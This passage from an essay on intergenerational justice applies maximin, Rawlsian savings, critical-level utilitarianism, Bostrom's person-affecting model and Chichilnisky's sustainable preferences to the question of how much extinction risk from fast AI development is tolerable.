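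The value of prevention therefore depends on how long the danger lasts. In Thorstad's model, reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the same reduction is worth a tenth of a century. FAST resembles the short danger because its risk comes only once, but Thorstad doubts that real risks will fall this way, since later technologies may be more destructive. Even if every later generation faced a new 10% danger of its own, the tolerated risk in the base case would be only 4.6%, which is still too low to make FAST acceptable.

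## Protecting the worst-off generation: maximin

The criteria so far all add or average utilities, so gains for prosperous later generations can justify making a poor generation poorer. Maximin rules this out because it ranks utility streams by the utility of their worst-off generation. Economists often call it Rawlsian, although Rawls declined to apply it between generations.

### Comparing the worst-off

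Maximin ranks (0.51, 0.51, 0.51, …) above (0.50, 1, 1, …) because its lowest utility is 0.51 rather than 0.50. If a stream has no lowest utility, as in (1, 1/2, 1/3, …), its score is the level that the utilities fall towards, here 0. The date of the worst-off generation makes no difference, so maximin satisfies even full anonymity. Maximin also needs less information than a sum does, because an analyst comparing two streams whose outcomes are certain only has to know which generation is worse off, not by how much.

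Maximin ignores gains to everyone except the worst-off generation. Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, fixes this by breaking ties. If the worst-off generations are equally well off, it compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. It therefore ranks (0.5, 0.9, 0.9, …) above (0.5, 0.6, 0.9, …), which maximin treats as equally good. Leximin satisfies anonymity and Pareto, but Asheim notes in *Sustainable Intergenerational Preferences* that it is incomplete and can't be represented by a numerical score. One way to apply it to endless streams is to compare them up to each generation in turn, as overtaking does, but like overtaking, this method can't rank two streams if the lead keeps switching between them.

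The usual argument for maximin starts from the Hammond equity axiom. Like Strong Equity, it favors the worse-off of two generations however much the better-off one loses, but it requires only that the new stream be at least as good, whereas Strong Equity requires it to be better. *Axiomatic Re-examination of the Maximin Principle in Arrow-Dasgupta Economy* (Suga and Udagawa, 2007) considers an economy in which capital is productive and each generation cares only about its own consumption. If a complete ranking satisfies Hammond equity and weak Pareto, and always has a best plan, that plan is the one maximin selects, which gives every generation the same consumption.

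### No saving for richer successors

Suppose each generation inherits some capital, consumes part of it and leaves the rest, which doubles before the next generation inherits it. Starting with 240 units, every generation can consume 120 forever, since the 120 left over grows back to 240. If generation 0 consumed 119 instead, generation 1 would inherit 242, and every generation from then on could consume 121. Under maximin, this is worse, because the worst-off generation would consume 119 instead of 120.

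Maximin would reject the sacrifice even if later generations gained a thousand units each. Simmons (1975) concludes in *Intertemporal Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* that, under maximin, an economy that starts in poverty is "doomed to poverty". This is the main objection to maximin between generations, and it is serious because almost everything that makes people today richer than their ancestors depends on earlier generations having left more than they received.

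Leximin faces the same objection. It counts gains to richer generations only when the poorest lose nothing, but saving takes from the poorest, so Asheim criticises leximin for perpetuating poverty.

Another reply is to apply maximin only where investment is productive. Piacquadio (2014), in *Intergenerational Egalitarianism*, points out that combining equality with efficiency requires some minimum productivity, which rules out cases like Gale's cake. With capital that doubles, every generation can consume 120, and no other plan makes anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Maximin can therefore avoid waste, but the more productive the investment, the more later generations lose when a poor generation declines to save.

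Maximin looks better when the stock is a fishery or a forest. In that case, leaving the stock as large as one found it is a reasonable standard of conservation, whereas discounting might permit a society to deplete it.

### Rawls's just savings principle

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He called this the difference principle and meant it for people who cooperate with one another. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, explains why Rawls did not extend it to saving. Inequality within a generation can benefit both the better-off and the worse-off, for example if higher pay for some raises what everyone produces. But saving benefits only later generations, so the poor people who save first get nothing back.

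Yet Rawls thought it would be disastrous for a generation to consume everything, even to help its own poor. He proposed a separate just savings principle, which takes priority over the difference principle. While a society is still building just institutions, richer generations save at a higher rate because saving burdens them less. Once those institutions are secure, a generation only has to maintain them and the capital they depend on, and justice does not require it to make its successors richer. Rawls did not specify the savings rates, so the principle limits what a generation owes but does not rank utility streams.

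Rawls had more trouble explaining why anyone would agree to a savings principle. In his original position, the people choosing principles all belong to one generation but do not know which, and they care only about their own interests. Their ancestors have already saved or not, so they gain nothing by agreeing to save. Rawls first supposed that they represent family lines and care about their descendants. The philosopher Jane English objected that this builds the conclusion into the premises. Rawls later asked them to choose the savings rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

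This helps only if earlier generations existed. Picchio illustrates the difficulty with levels of income and wealth. Without saving, every generation has 2. With Rawls's kind of saving, the first generation has 1, the second has 3 and all later ones have 5. Someone who might belong to any generation and guards against the worst case would choose no saving, which gives everyone 2.

Picchio replies that the people choosing should aim for the best possible result, a rule known as maximax, instead of guarding against the worst. He argues that they cannot estimate their chance of being in the first generation, they have much to gain, and the worst result is tolerable because poor generations save little. But maximax gives no weight to the first generation's loss, so only the prior requirement that the loss be tolerable protects that generation. Picchio also accepts that his approach favours savings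 rules that require continual growth, which Rawls wanted to avoid.

### Exhaustible resources

Robert Solow applied maximin to economic growth in 1974, despite Rawls's reservations. He found that with a constant population and no technical progress, the first generation should have zero net saving. If the population grows, that generation should invest only enough to keep capital per head constant.

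His harder case was an economy that depends on a finite resource, such as oil. Some investment is then necessary just to prevent decline. Let yearly output be

Q = KᵃRᵇ,

where K is capital, R is the amount of the resource used that year, and the amount of labour is constant. The exponents a and b are the shares of output that go to the owners of capital and of the resource. Solow showed that consumption can stay constant for ever if a is larger than b, because machines can replace the resource fast enough.

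Suppose a = 0.3, b = 0.1, output is 100 a year and capital is 300. The resource earns its owners 10 a year. Society invests that 10 in new capital and consumes the other 90.

| Year | Capital | Resource use, compared with year 0 | Output | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100% | 100 | 90 |
| 30 | 600 | 12.5% | 100 | 90 |
| 60 | 900 | 3.7% | 100 | 90 |
| 90 | 1,200 | 1.6% | 100 | 90 |

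Resource use falls so quickly that all future use adds up to only 15 times the amount used in the first year, so a reserve of that size lasts forever. If b were as large as a, use would fall too slowly, the total would be infinite, and no positive level of consumption could last. The result also assumes that, given enough capital, output never needs more than a trace of the resource.

In 1977 John Hartwick showed that Solow's mathematics implied an investment rule, which is to invest all the income from exhaustible resources in reproducible capital. In the example, capital grows by 10 a year while the resource loses 10 in value, so total net investment is zero. The rule keeps consumption constant only if extraction is efficient, which requires the price of the resource to rise at the rate of return on capital.

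Even with these rules, a constant total can hide hardship within a generation. *Intragenerational Inequality Aversion and Intergenerational Equity* (Cairns, Del Campo and Martinet, 2021) models a rich and a poor country with the same technology and no transfers between them. Capital is more productive where it is scarce, so a planner who wants the highest constant world consumption keeps consumption in the poor country as low as possible and invests the difference there. The two countries eventually converge, but the sacrifice falls on the world's poorest people. If the planner also dislikes inequality within generations, the poor country sacrifices less and every generation's welfare is somewhat lower. An analyst who gives each generation a single number should therefore check how it was calculated before claiming that maximin protects the poor.

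### Parents who care about their children

Arrow (1973) and Dasgupta (1974) took up Rawls's first suggestion, that people care about their descendants. In the version that Suga and Udagawa present, a generation's welfare depends on its own consumption and, with smaller weights, on the consumption of the next few generations. Maximin then protects the generation with the lowest welfare in this broader sense.

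In this example, capital doubles as in the earlier economy, and a generation's welfare is the logarithm of its own consumption plus 0.8 times the logarithm of its children's consumption. The table shows four ways of using the initial 240 units.

| Plan | Consumption of generations 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Welfare of generation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No net saving | 120, 120, 120, 120 | 8.62 |
| Arrow's maximin plan | 100, 160, 100, 160 | 8.67 |
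| Each generation recalculates the maximin plan | 100, 117, 136, 159 | 8.41 |
| Dasgupta's equilibrium | 133, 119, 105, 94 | 8.71 |

Under Arrow's plan, generation 0 gives up 20 units so that its children can have 40 more. The children are then better off than their parents, so maximin lets them spend the whole gain and leave 240 again. Consumption follows a saw-tooth pattern forever. Arrow proved that this happens whenever the return on capital multiplied by the weight on descendants is more than 1, as it is here (2 × 0.8 = 1.6). If people care about more generations, each rise lasts longer, but capital still returns to where it started, so altruism leads to saving but not to lasting growth.

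The plan is also inconsistent over time. Generation 1 inherits 280 and consumes 117 instead of 160 if it recalculates the maximin plan from there. If every generation does the same, the economy does grow, but generation 0 is worse off than if nobody had saved, because its children pass much of its gift on to grandchildren whose consumption it does not value.

Dasgupta avoided this inconsistency by looking for savings rates that no generation would want to change, given what its successors do. In this example, each generation saves four-ninths of its capital, and consumption shrinks by a ninth from one generation to the next. Simmons notes that such an equilibrium may be inefficient, as it is here. If generation 0 saved one more unit and generation 1 spent both of the resulting units, both generations would be better off. But generation 1 would save four-ninths of them, so generation 0 doesn't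 save the extra unit.

Higher productivity helps more when parents care about their children than it does under plain maximin. If capital tripled between generations, saving four-ninths of it would make it grow by a third each generation, and a poor society would escape poverty without anyone acting against their own preferences. So how far altruism answers the objection depends on how much parents care and how productive their savings are.

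People may also save for themselves. HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* describes a model by Edmund Phelps and John Riley in which generations overlap, so those who save when young can recover part of the cost when old. In this model, even maximin does not require net saving to be zero.

### Uncertainty about the discount factor

Maximin can also arise from caution about discounting. Ha-Huy (2019), in *A tale of two Rawlsian criteria*, compares it with the criterion of a planner who does not know which discount factor is right. For every discount factor β between 0 and 1, this planner multiplies a stream's discounted sum, W, by (1 − β), then keeps the lowest result.

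Maximin and the cautious discounter can rank streams differently. Maximin gives (0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, …) a score of 0.5. The cautious discounter gives it 0.8, its lowest discounted value, which occurs at β = 0.5. This score stays above 0.5 because no discount factor puts all the weight on generation 1. Maximin therefore ranks the stream below a constant 0.6, while the cautious discounter ranks it above.

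Ha-Huy nevertheless proves that both criteria lead to the same choice for a society that manages a renewable stock. The golden rule is the stock size that allows the highest sustainable consumption. At or below it, keeping the stock constant is the unique best plan under both criteria. Consuming more now scores badly when β is close to 1, and saving for later scores badly when β is close to 0. Above the golden rule, maximin has many best plans, all of which run the stock down towards that level, and they are also best for the cautious discounter.

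A planner who is cautious about discounting refuses to save, and so keeps a poor society poor, only if the planner considers extremely high discount rates that nobody defends. Ha-Huy builds on an earlier theorem, proved with Jean-Pierre Drugeon and Thi Do Hanh Nguyen, that covers a narrower range. If the discount factor β ranges from 0.55 to 0.97, which corresponds to discount rates of 2% to 0.1% a year, a poor society saves until the return on its capital has fallen to 2% a year.

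### FAST and SLOW when humanity survives

How maximin ranks a risk of extinction depends on whether generations that never exist count as the worst off, so suppose for now that survival is certain. Generation 0 is then the worst off under both options, so maximin ranks FAST higher, by 0.60 to 0.50. Leximin gives the same ranking. Ha-Huy's cautious discounter gives the same two scores, because both streams score lowest as β approaches 0.

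Pareto already ranks FAST above SLOW, but maximin would do so even if waiting made AI permanently more beneficial, so that generation 2 and all its successors had 1 under SLOW instead of 0.90. This is because the delay would still make the poorest generation poorer.

Caring about its children alone would not change generation 0's preference, because generation 1 also does better under FAST, by 0.30. The grandchildren, generation 2, are the first to gain from waiting. Even if generation 0 valued its descendants' utility as much as its own, it would prefer to wait only if it cared about every generation through at least generation 6, whose members live 180 years later.

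## Whether generations that never exist count as worst off

If AI wipes out humanity, infinitely many generations never exist. How maximin ranks FAST and SLOW depends on whether those generations count as badly off. An analyst can leave them out, because a generation with no members has no welfare. The analyst can also assign each of them a fixed welfare level such as 0, as the running example has provisionally done. A third option is to set a critical level, the welfare above which adding a generation counts as an improvement. Losing a generation is then bad only if its members would have lived above that level.

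### What maximin recommends

SLOW scores 0.50 under all of these treatments because all its generations exist, and FAST scores 0.60 under all of them if humanity survives. The treatments differ only in FAST's score if humanity does not survive.

An analyst who leaves out generations that never exist gives extinction a score of 0.60, because generation 0 is the only one counted. FAST then scores 0.60 whatever happens, and maximin ranks it first at every p, even if extinction is certain.

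Entering missing generations at 0 gives extinction a score of 0. FAST's expected score is then 0.60 × (1 − p), which equals SLOW's 0.50 at p = 1/6, so the tolerated risk is 16.7%. FAST still wins in the base case, by 0.54 to 0.50.

This calculation averages the two outcomes. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) distinguishes averaging maximin scores from a more pessimistic rule, which judges an option by its least valuable possible outcome. If missing generations count as 0, the pessimistic rule ranks SLOW above FAST at any positive p, even one in a billion, because FAST might score 0 and SLOW cannot score less than 0.50. But if the analyst leaves missing generations out, so that extinction does not count as a bad outcome, the same rule ranks FAST above SLOW at every p.

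The entry of 0 has a further problem, which does not arise in the example because SLOW carries no risk there. Suppose a background hazard makes it certain that humanity will end some day under either option. Every possible history then contains missing generations and scores 0, so maximin ranks all policies as equally good, including any that would impoverish everyone alive. The analyst can avoid this by counting generations only up to a chosen date. The background hazard then lowers the scores of FAST and SLOW in the same proportion, and the tolerated risk is again 1/6.

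### The case for leaving missing generations out

A generation that never exists contains nobody who is poor, ill or disappointed. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) states two principles that express this thought: an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for no one, and an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. He imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years in a way that leaves them unable to have children, and that everyone chooses to do so. On these principles, their choice would not be wrong and the outcome would not be worse, even though human history would end when they died.

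Contractualism gives a related reason. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it is ruled out by principles that no one could reasonably reject, and someone who never exists cannot reject anything. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2020), considers four possible objections to extinction: it prevents millions of births, it ends rational life and civilisation, it makes existing people suffer or die, and it causes them psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. In the running example, nobody in generation 0 dies early, so trauma is the main objection left. If fear of the coming catastrophe cut generation 0's utility under FAST from 0.60 to below 0.50, maximin would rank SLOW above FAST even with missing generations left out.

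*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) contrasts equivalence views with further-loss views. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens. On further-loss views, the loss of the future makes it worse. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if humanity did not continue. Leaving out generations that never exist fits an equivalence view best.

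Parfit rejects both of his principles because of what he calls the non-identity problem. Clare can conceive a child now who will live to 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait, even though conceiving now would be worse for no one, since the child who lives to 40 would otherwise never exist. Large policies also change which people come to exist, because they affect who meets whom and when they have children.

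FAST and SLOW would also lead to different people being born. Suppose FAST were certain to leave every generation after generation 0 alive but at a utility of 0.20. If everyone in those generations owed their existence to the choice of FAST, it would be worse for none of them, and under Parfit's two principles their low utility would be no reason to avoid it. Maximin that leaves out missing generations would still reject FAST, because the lowest utility would be 0.20 under FAST and 0.50 under SLOW. An analyst can therefore protect whoever comes to exist while ignoring those who never do, but needs a justification other than that extinction is worse for no one.

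### Extinction as a loss

Parfit holds instead that existence can benefit people. Many philosophers object that a benefit must leave someone better off than they would otherwise have been, and nobody is worse off for never existing. Parfit replies with the case of Sam, who will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. It would be worse if Sam existed, even though otherwise there would be no Sam to be better off. If a life can be bad for someone without this comparison, it can also be good for them.

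Parfit therefore accepts a wider principle, on which an outcome is in one way worse if it would benefit people less than another outcome would, even if the people are not the same. On this principle, ending humanity would be much worse because of the good lives it would prevent. He grants that nobody exists to complain about not having been born, but argues that people who exist and have good lives have reason to be grateful. He also notes that Scanlon did not intend contractualism to cover all of morality.

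This is a good argument for counting extinction as a loss, but it gives little support to the claim that missing generations are the worst off. Parfit himself writes that "never existing is not a way of being badly off". On his view, extinction is bad because of the amount of good it prevents, which is a consideration for a utilitarian sum. Maximin ranks outcomes only by how well off the worst-off are, regardless of the amount of good, so an analyst who enters missing generations at 0 is using maximin for a purpose it doesn't fit.

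Extinction might also be bad for reasons unrelated to anyone's welfare. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* observes that many people consider extinction a tragedy but disagree about why. Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2020) contrasts the idea that we should maximise the number of happy lives with the idea that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth sustaining for its own sake. Beard and Kaczmarek's *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019) disagrees with Finneron-Burns and Frick, who both deny that preventing good lives is part of what makes extinction wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek trace this denial to an assumption about the moral standing of merely possible people.

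Final value cannot go into a utility stream, because it is not any generation's welfare. But an analyst could leave out missing generations and deduct a fixed amount from the score if humanity ends after generation 0. The tolerated risk is then 0.1 divided by the deduction. Deducting 0.60 gives 1/6 again, while deducting 10 gives 1%. A deduction makes the judgement about extinction explicit, whereas that judgement is easy to miss when missing generations are entered as 0, because the 0 looks like a blank.

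### Why 0 is not a neutral entry

Suppose generation 0 has welfare of 0.60 and every later generation would have 0.01, a life barely worth living. Maximin ranks this future above extinction (0.01 to 0) if missing generations are counted at 0, but below extinction (0.01 to 0.60) if they are left out.

If maximin leaves out generations that never exist, even a small permanent decline makes extinction an improvement. For example, if later generations would have 0.59, maximin would still rank humanity ending with generation 0 above continuing, because continuing would create a generation slightly worse off than the present one. This is hard to accept, and it is probably the best reason for counting missing generations.

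Entering 0 for the missing generations avoids that result, but makes the ranking depend on where the utility scale starts. For a fixed set of generations, the starting point doesn't affect maximin's ranking, since adding 1 to every generation's utility adds 1 to every score. But when the missing generations stay at 0 while every other generation's utility rises by 1, SLOW scores 1.50 and FAST scores 1.60 if humanity survives, so the tolerated risk falls from 16.7% to 6.3%.

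Moving the starting point up has the opposite effect. If the analyst sets 0 at a decent life instead of a neutral one, and places a decent life at 0.40 on the original scale, SLOW scores 0.10 and FAST scores 0.20 if humanity survives, so the tolerated risk is 50%. In general, if missing generations are assigned a level e on the original scale, where e is less than 0.50, the tolerated risk is 0.1/(0.6 − e).

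| Level entered for a missing generation | Tolerated risk, averaging outcomes | Tolerated risk, judging by the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.3% | 0 |
| 0 | 16.7% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 28.6% | 0 |
| 0.40 | 50% | 0 |
| Above 0.50 | No limit | No limit |
| Left out | No limit | No limit |

An analyst who reports a figure from this table should explain what a utility of 0 means and justify assigning it to nonexistence with a better reason than that 0 was the spreadsheet's default.

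### Critical levels

Critical levels come from attempts to extend utilitarianism to populations of different sizes. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) survey these extensions, along with the treatment of uncertainty. Critical-level utilitarians add up each person's lifetime wellbeing minus a critical level α. A life at α adds nothing, a life below it makes the outcome worse, and a person who never exists counts as 0.

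In *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, Nakano and Nishimura (2026) use this rule to work out how many generations a family line should have. In one case, the family starts with 150 units of a resource that does not grow, and a generation reaches the critical level by consuming 1 unit. The best plan is to have 55 generations, each consuming about 2.7 units, and then stop, which they call "altruistic termination". A longer line would spread the resource too thinly, and an endless one would push nearly every generation below the critical level. Gale's endless cake therefore has a best division if the planner can choose when to stop, although it has none among infinitely many generations. In a sufficiently productive economy, the best plan is to continue forever.

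A higher α makes losing the future less bad. The table applies critical-level utilitarianism to FAST and SLOW, with a background hazard of 3% per generation and each generation weighted by its chance of existing.

| Critical level α | Value of the future at stake | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.1 | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 12.9 | 3.0% |
| 0.80 | 3.2 | 12.1% |
| 0.85 | 1.6 | 24.2% |

At α = 0.90, lives after the arrival of AI only just reach the critical level, so no value is lost if they never exist, and FAST ranks higher at every p. But a critical level above 0.50 would imply that the lives of generation 0 under SLOW make the world worse. Few people would say that of their own lives, so the lower half of the table is hard to defend.

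Even so, it is hard to name one exact level. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga's *Population ethics with thresholds* questions the usual requirement that a theory rank every pair of populations. Suppose an analyst will say only that α lies between 0 and 0.50. FAST then ranks higher at risks below 1.3%, and SLOW at risks above 3.0%. Between those figures, the analyst can decline to rank the two options.

Combining a fixed critical level with maximin leads to a contradiction. Suppose that adding a generation at 0.30 makes a history neither better nor worse. Then a history with one generation at 0.60 is as good as one with generations at 0.60 and 0.30, and a history with one generation at 0.70 is as good as one with generations at 0.70 and 0.30. Maximin ranks the two longer histories equally because the worst-off generation is at 0.30 in both. The two shorter histories must then be equally good, but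 maximin ranks the one at 0.70 higher. Leximin avoids this contradiction because it compares the better-off generations when the worst-off are tied.

Bossert's *Maximin welfare orderings with variable population size* studies how maximin could compare populations of different sizes. One approach is to multiply the utility of the worst-off by a number that grows with the population. If that number is the count of generations, ten generations at a utility of 0.60 score 6. Adding an eleventh at 0.55 raises the score to 6.05, but adding one at 0.50 lowers it to 5.5. Under this rule, it is better for humanity to continue if the next generation is slightly worse off, but not if it is much worse off.

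Principles other than maximin can also lead to reluctance to add people. In *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020) argue from the non-identity problem that, because different policies lead to different people, nothing links the people who occupy the same position in two streams. They take this as a reason for full anonymity, under which rearranging even infinitely many positions makes no difference. Full anonymity and four milder axioms together imply that adding people to an infinite population never makes the outcome better.

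Suppose infinitely many people each have a welfare level of 0.90, and we add one person at 0.60 to the front of the stream, moving everyone else back one place. The new stream is the same as if the first person had fallen from 0.90 to 0.60, which is worse. Adding a person at 0.90 leaves the stream unchanged. The argument depends on the population being infinite under every policy, so it does not imply that extinction would be harmless.

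### Maximin when any generation may be the last

*Intergenerational justice when future worlds are uncertain* (Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre, 2010) applies maximin to a world where humanity may disappear at any date, with a probability that no policy affects. An imagined "Ethical Observer" chooses the plan with the highest expected score. The observer may be a utilitarian, a Rawlsian who uses maximin, or a Rawlsian who also corrects for population size.

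When generations share a cake that cannot grow, the utilitarian and the Rawlsian recommend the same division. To see why, suppose the hazard h is constant and the Rawlsian considers only generations that live. If each generation eats less than the one before, the last generation to live is always the worst off. The chance that a given generation is the last is h times its chance of existing. The Rawlsian's expected score is therefore h times the utilitarian's, so the same declining plan is best for both. No other plan is better for the Rawlsian, because the worst-off generation is never better off than the last one.

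If h is 10% and utility is the logarithm of consumption, each generation consumes a tenth of what remains, so consumption falls by 10% from one generation to the next, even though the observer cares only about the worst-off. Without a risk of extinction, maximin would never favour an early generation at the expense of a later, poorer one. It does so here because the poorest generations will probably never live.

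In a productive economy, the two observers usually disagree. But Llavador and colleagues found that when the utilitarian's expected total has no finite limit, the Rawlsian who corrects for population size should ignore the risk of extinction. This is probably because investment then grows faster than the chance that anyone will survive to enjoy it shrinks. Resources do more expected good in later generations, so this Rawlsian keeps passing them on until later generations are as well off as earlier ones. Passing on more would make earlier generations the worst off. The result is the equal division that maximin would recommend if survival were certain.

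The model does not directly rank FAST and SLOW because no policy in it affects the hazard. Multiplying the worst-off generation's utility by the number of generations does rank them. At a background hazard of 3%, SLOW has an expected 33.3 generations and scores 0.50 × 33.3 = 16.7. FAST scores 0.60 × (1 + 32.3(1 − p)), which equals SLOW's score at a risk p of 17.2%, the most this criterion tolerates. This is close to 1/6, and the calculation does not require assigning a utility to generations that never exist.

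Under extinction discounting at the same hazard, only 1.3% is tolerable. Most of the difference comes from the population correction, which oddly counts generation 0's extra 0.10 once for every generation that ever lives. Under FAST, raising one generation's welfare by a fifth raises the whole future's score by a fifth.

### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's analysis of AI is the clearest of those that leave out future generations. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He finds that launching at once is better than never launching if the risk of catastrophe is below 97%, but this assumes people would gain more than a thousand years of life. If they gained only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33.3%, or 66.7% if life also became twice as good.

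He then lets society wait while researchers make AI safer. People die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 2.5% before a successful launch and m₁ = 0.07% after it, and the risk of catastrophe falls at a steady rate r. Life expectancy is highest if society launches as soon as the risk is no greater than

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety does not improve, the highest risk at which society should go ahead is 97%, as in the simpler model. That threshold drops to 18.6% if the risk falls by 10% a year, and to 3.4% if the risk halves every year. When the risk falls by 10% a year, society should wait about eight months if it starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%.

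SLOW takes a generation. At Bostrom's mortality rate, about 53% of the people now alive would die during a 30-year wait. Even if the wait removed all the risk, launching immediately would give people now alive a higher life expectancy at any risk below 51%. This is roughly the tolerated risk for FAST if only existing people count and the catastrophe would kill them.

In a fuller version, Bostrom discounts later years and assumes that life after AI is twice as good and that extra years matter less to people who already expect long lives. Launching at the best time can still carry a 70.8% risk if safety improves by only 0.1% a year. He also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study a system that is ready to deploy. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it.

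Giving priority to the worse off usually favors developing AI sooner. People who are poor, sick or old have less to lose and more to gain, and many of them do not have time to wait. But this depends on who counts as badly off. If it is people with few years left, the old have a stronger claim and the case for speed grows. If it is people who have not yet had a full life of about seventy years, the young have the stronger claim and society should wait considerably longer. Bostrom rejects the idea that years after seventy add little. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

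Unlike maximin across generations, this priority covers only people already alive. That restriction can change how much risk is acceptable. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity as a whole, while selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

In Bostrom's model, as for Jones's planner, a 50% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of half the population, because life expectancy is the same in both cases.

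Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work and says that his results do not by themselves support any policy. Nobody fully controls the timing of AI, and trying to delay it could push development into secret or military programmes, or turn a short pause into a permanent ban.

Critics doubt that such caveats are enough. In a discussion of Bostrom's paper on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that counting years of life leaves these wishes out. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours delay, while concern for ageing parents favours speed. He left the wish that the world not end for a separate analysis. He also said that he does not endorse the focus on existing people as a complete view, though it may be part of a more plausible one.

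Another commenter asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. The 97% cut-off implies that they should have risked humanity's survival on any project with more than a 3% chance of giving them 1,400 years of life. A few such gambles would probably have ended human history long ago. The objection is powerful because everyone now alive depends on earlier generations not having taken those gambles.

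One defender of the paper answered that most people care much more about those already alive than about distant descendants. He cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. The survey is some evidence about people's first reactions, but it doesn't show what they would think after considering how long the future might be, or whether first reactions are a good guide to what matters.

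In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom leaves out future people and says nothing about consent. Haggstrom thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. When Kulveit made a similar point, Bostrom replied that the trade-offs are worth analysing whoever makes the decision, just as a patient can study the odds before choosing surgery. That comparison works only for people who can choose. A global vote would protect the living from a gamble they had not accepted, but people not yet born would have no say.

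## Giving the far future a weight of its own: Chichilnisky's sustainable preferences

A ranking that counts only people now alive ignores everyone later, while the long-run average ignores any finite number of generations, including the present one. In the 1990s the economist and mathematician Graciela Chichilnisky looked for criteria that avoid both faults. Her solution was to add to the discounted sum a term that depends only on the infinitely distant future. The added term makes a discounter much more cautious about FAST, but only if humanity has some chance of lasting for ever.

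### Dictatorships of the present and the future

Chichilnisky's *What Is Sustainable Development?* splits a utility stream at a chosen generation into a cutoff, which keeps the utilities through that generation and sets all later ones to 0, and a tail, which does the reverse. Splitting (0.60, 0.90, 0.90, …) after generation 0 gives the cutoff (0.60, 0, 0, …) and the tail (0, 0.90, 0.90, …). The original stream is FAST if humanity survives, and the cutoff is FAST if it doesn't. Extinction always produces a cutoff if generations that never exist count as 0.

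A criterion is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is a date after which no change to later generations' utilities could reverse the ranking. Every discounted sum is a dictatorship of the present because utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the discounted utilities of everyone after a late enough date add up to too little to reverse the ranking.

At β = 0.55, for example, FAST ranks above SLOW if survival is certain, and generations 0 to 3 are enough to settle this. Even if everyone from generation 4 onward, starting 120 years from now, had 0 under FAST and 1 under SLOW, FAST would still win by 1.52 to 1.46. A lower discount rate only delays the point after which later generations can't change the ranking. At 0.1% a year, that point comes after about 146 generations, or 4,400 years.

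Chichilnisky's 1996 paper illustrates the problem by discounting the whole Earth's output 200 years from now at 5% a year. This divides the output by about 17,000, so $30 trillion would have a present value of $1.7 billion, which is very little to spend on preventing the planet's destruction. The paper mistakenly puts the present value at a few hundred thousand dollars, no more than the price of an apartment, which would require a discount rate of about 10%.

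Extinction discounting is also a dictatorship of the present, because its weights add up to a finite total. But this is a weaker objection when the weights reflect only each generation's chance of existing.

A dictatorship of the future has the opposite fault, because no change to a finite number of generations can reverse its rankings. The long-run average, for example, would rank FAST and SLOW equally if survival were certain, even if generation 0 had nothing under one of them.

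### The axioms and the theorems

Chichilnisky's two axioms rule out these two dictatorships. She calls a ranking a sustainable preference if it satisfies both axioms, is complete, and places a stream higher whenever some generation gains and none loses. Her first theorem shows that such rankings exist and that the usual criteria are not among them. Discounted sums fail the first axiom, and long-run averages fail the second. Overtaking is incomplete, and maximin ignores gains to anyone but the worst-off generation. Chichilnisky's own earlier criterion, which ranks streams by how soon every generation can meet its basic needs, also ignores gains that don't make this happen sooner.

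Her second theorem describes all sustainable preferences that are continuous and independent. Independence means that the rate at which one generation's utility can make up for another's does not depend on how well off they are. Every such ranking has the form

W = λ₀u₀ + λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + φ(u).

The weights λ are positive and have a finite total, but they need not shrink at a constant rate. The last term, φ(u), depends only on the tail, no matter how late the tail begins. The proof uses a 1952 theorem by Kôsaku Yosida and Edwin Hewitt, which splits any continuous additive score into these two parts. The first axiom then requires the tail term to be greater than zero, and the second requires the same of the weights.

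These axioms require less than "equal treatment of the present and the future", the phrase Chichilnisky later used for them. A criterion is not a dictatorship of the present if the tail reverses its ranking of even one pair of streams, so a tail weight of one in a billion is enough. The axioms also allow generation 0 to have far more weight than generation 1, so they don't imply anonymity.

The tail term's effect depends on its weight. Chichilnisky gives the example of an economy that needs trees and loses its forest for good unless the first few generations hold back. To put numbers on this, suppose that if generations 0 to 3 hold back, they have 0.5 each and every later generation has 0.6. If they don't, everyone has 0.6 through generation 7 and 0 from then on. At β = 0.55, destroying the forest has the higher discounted sum. With a tail term added, preserving the forest ranks higher if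 the tail has more than 12.5% of the total weight.

### A weight that belongs to no generation

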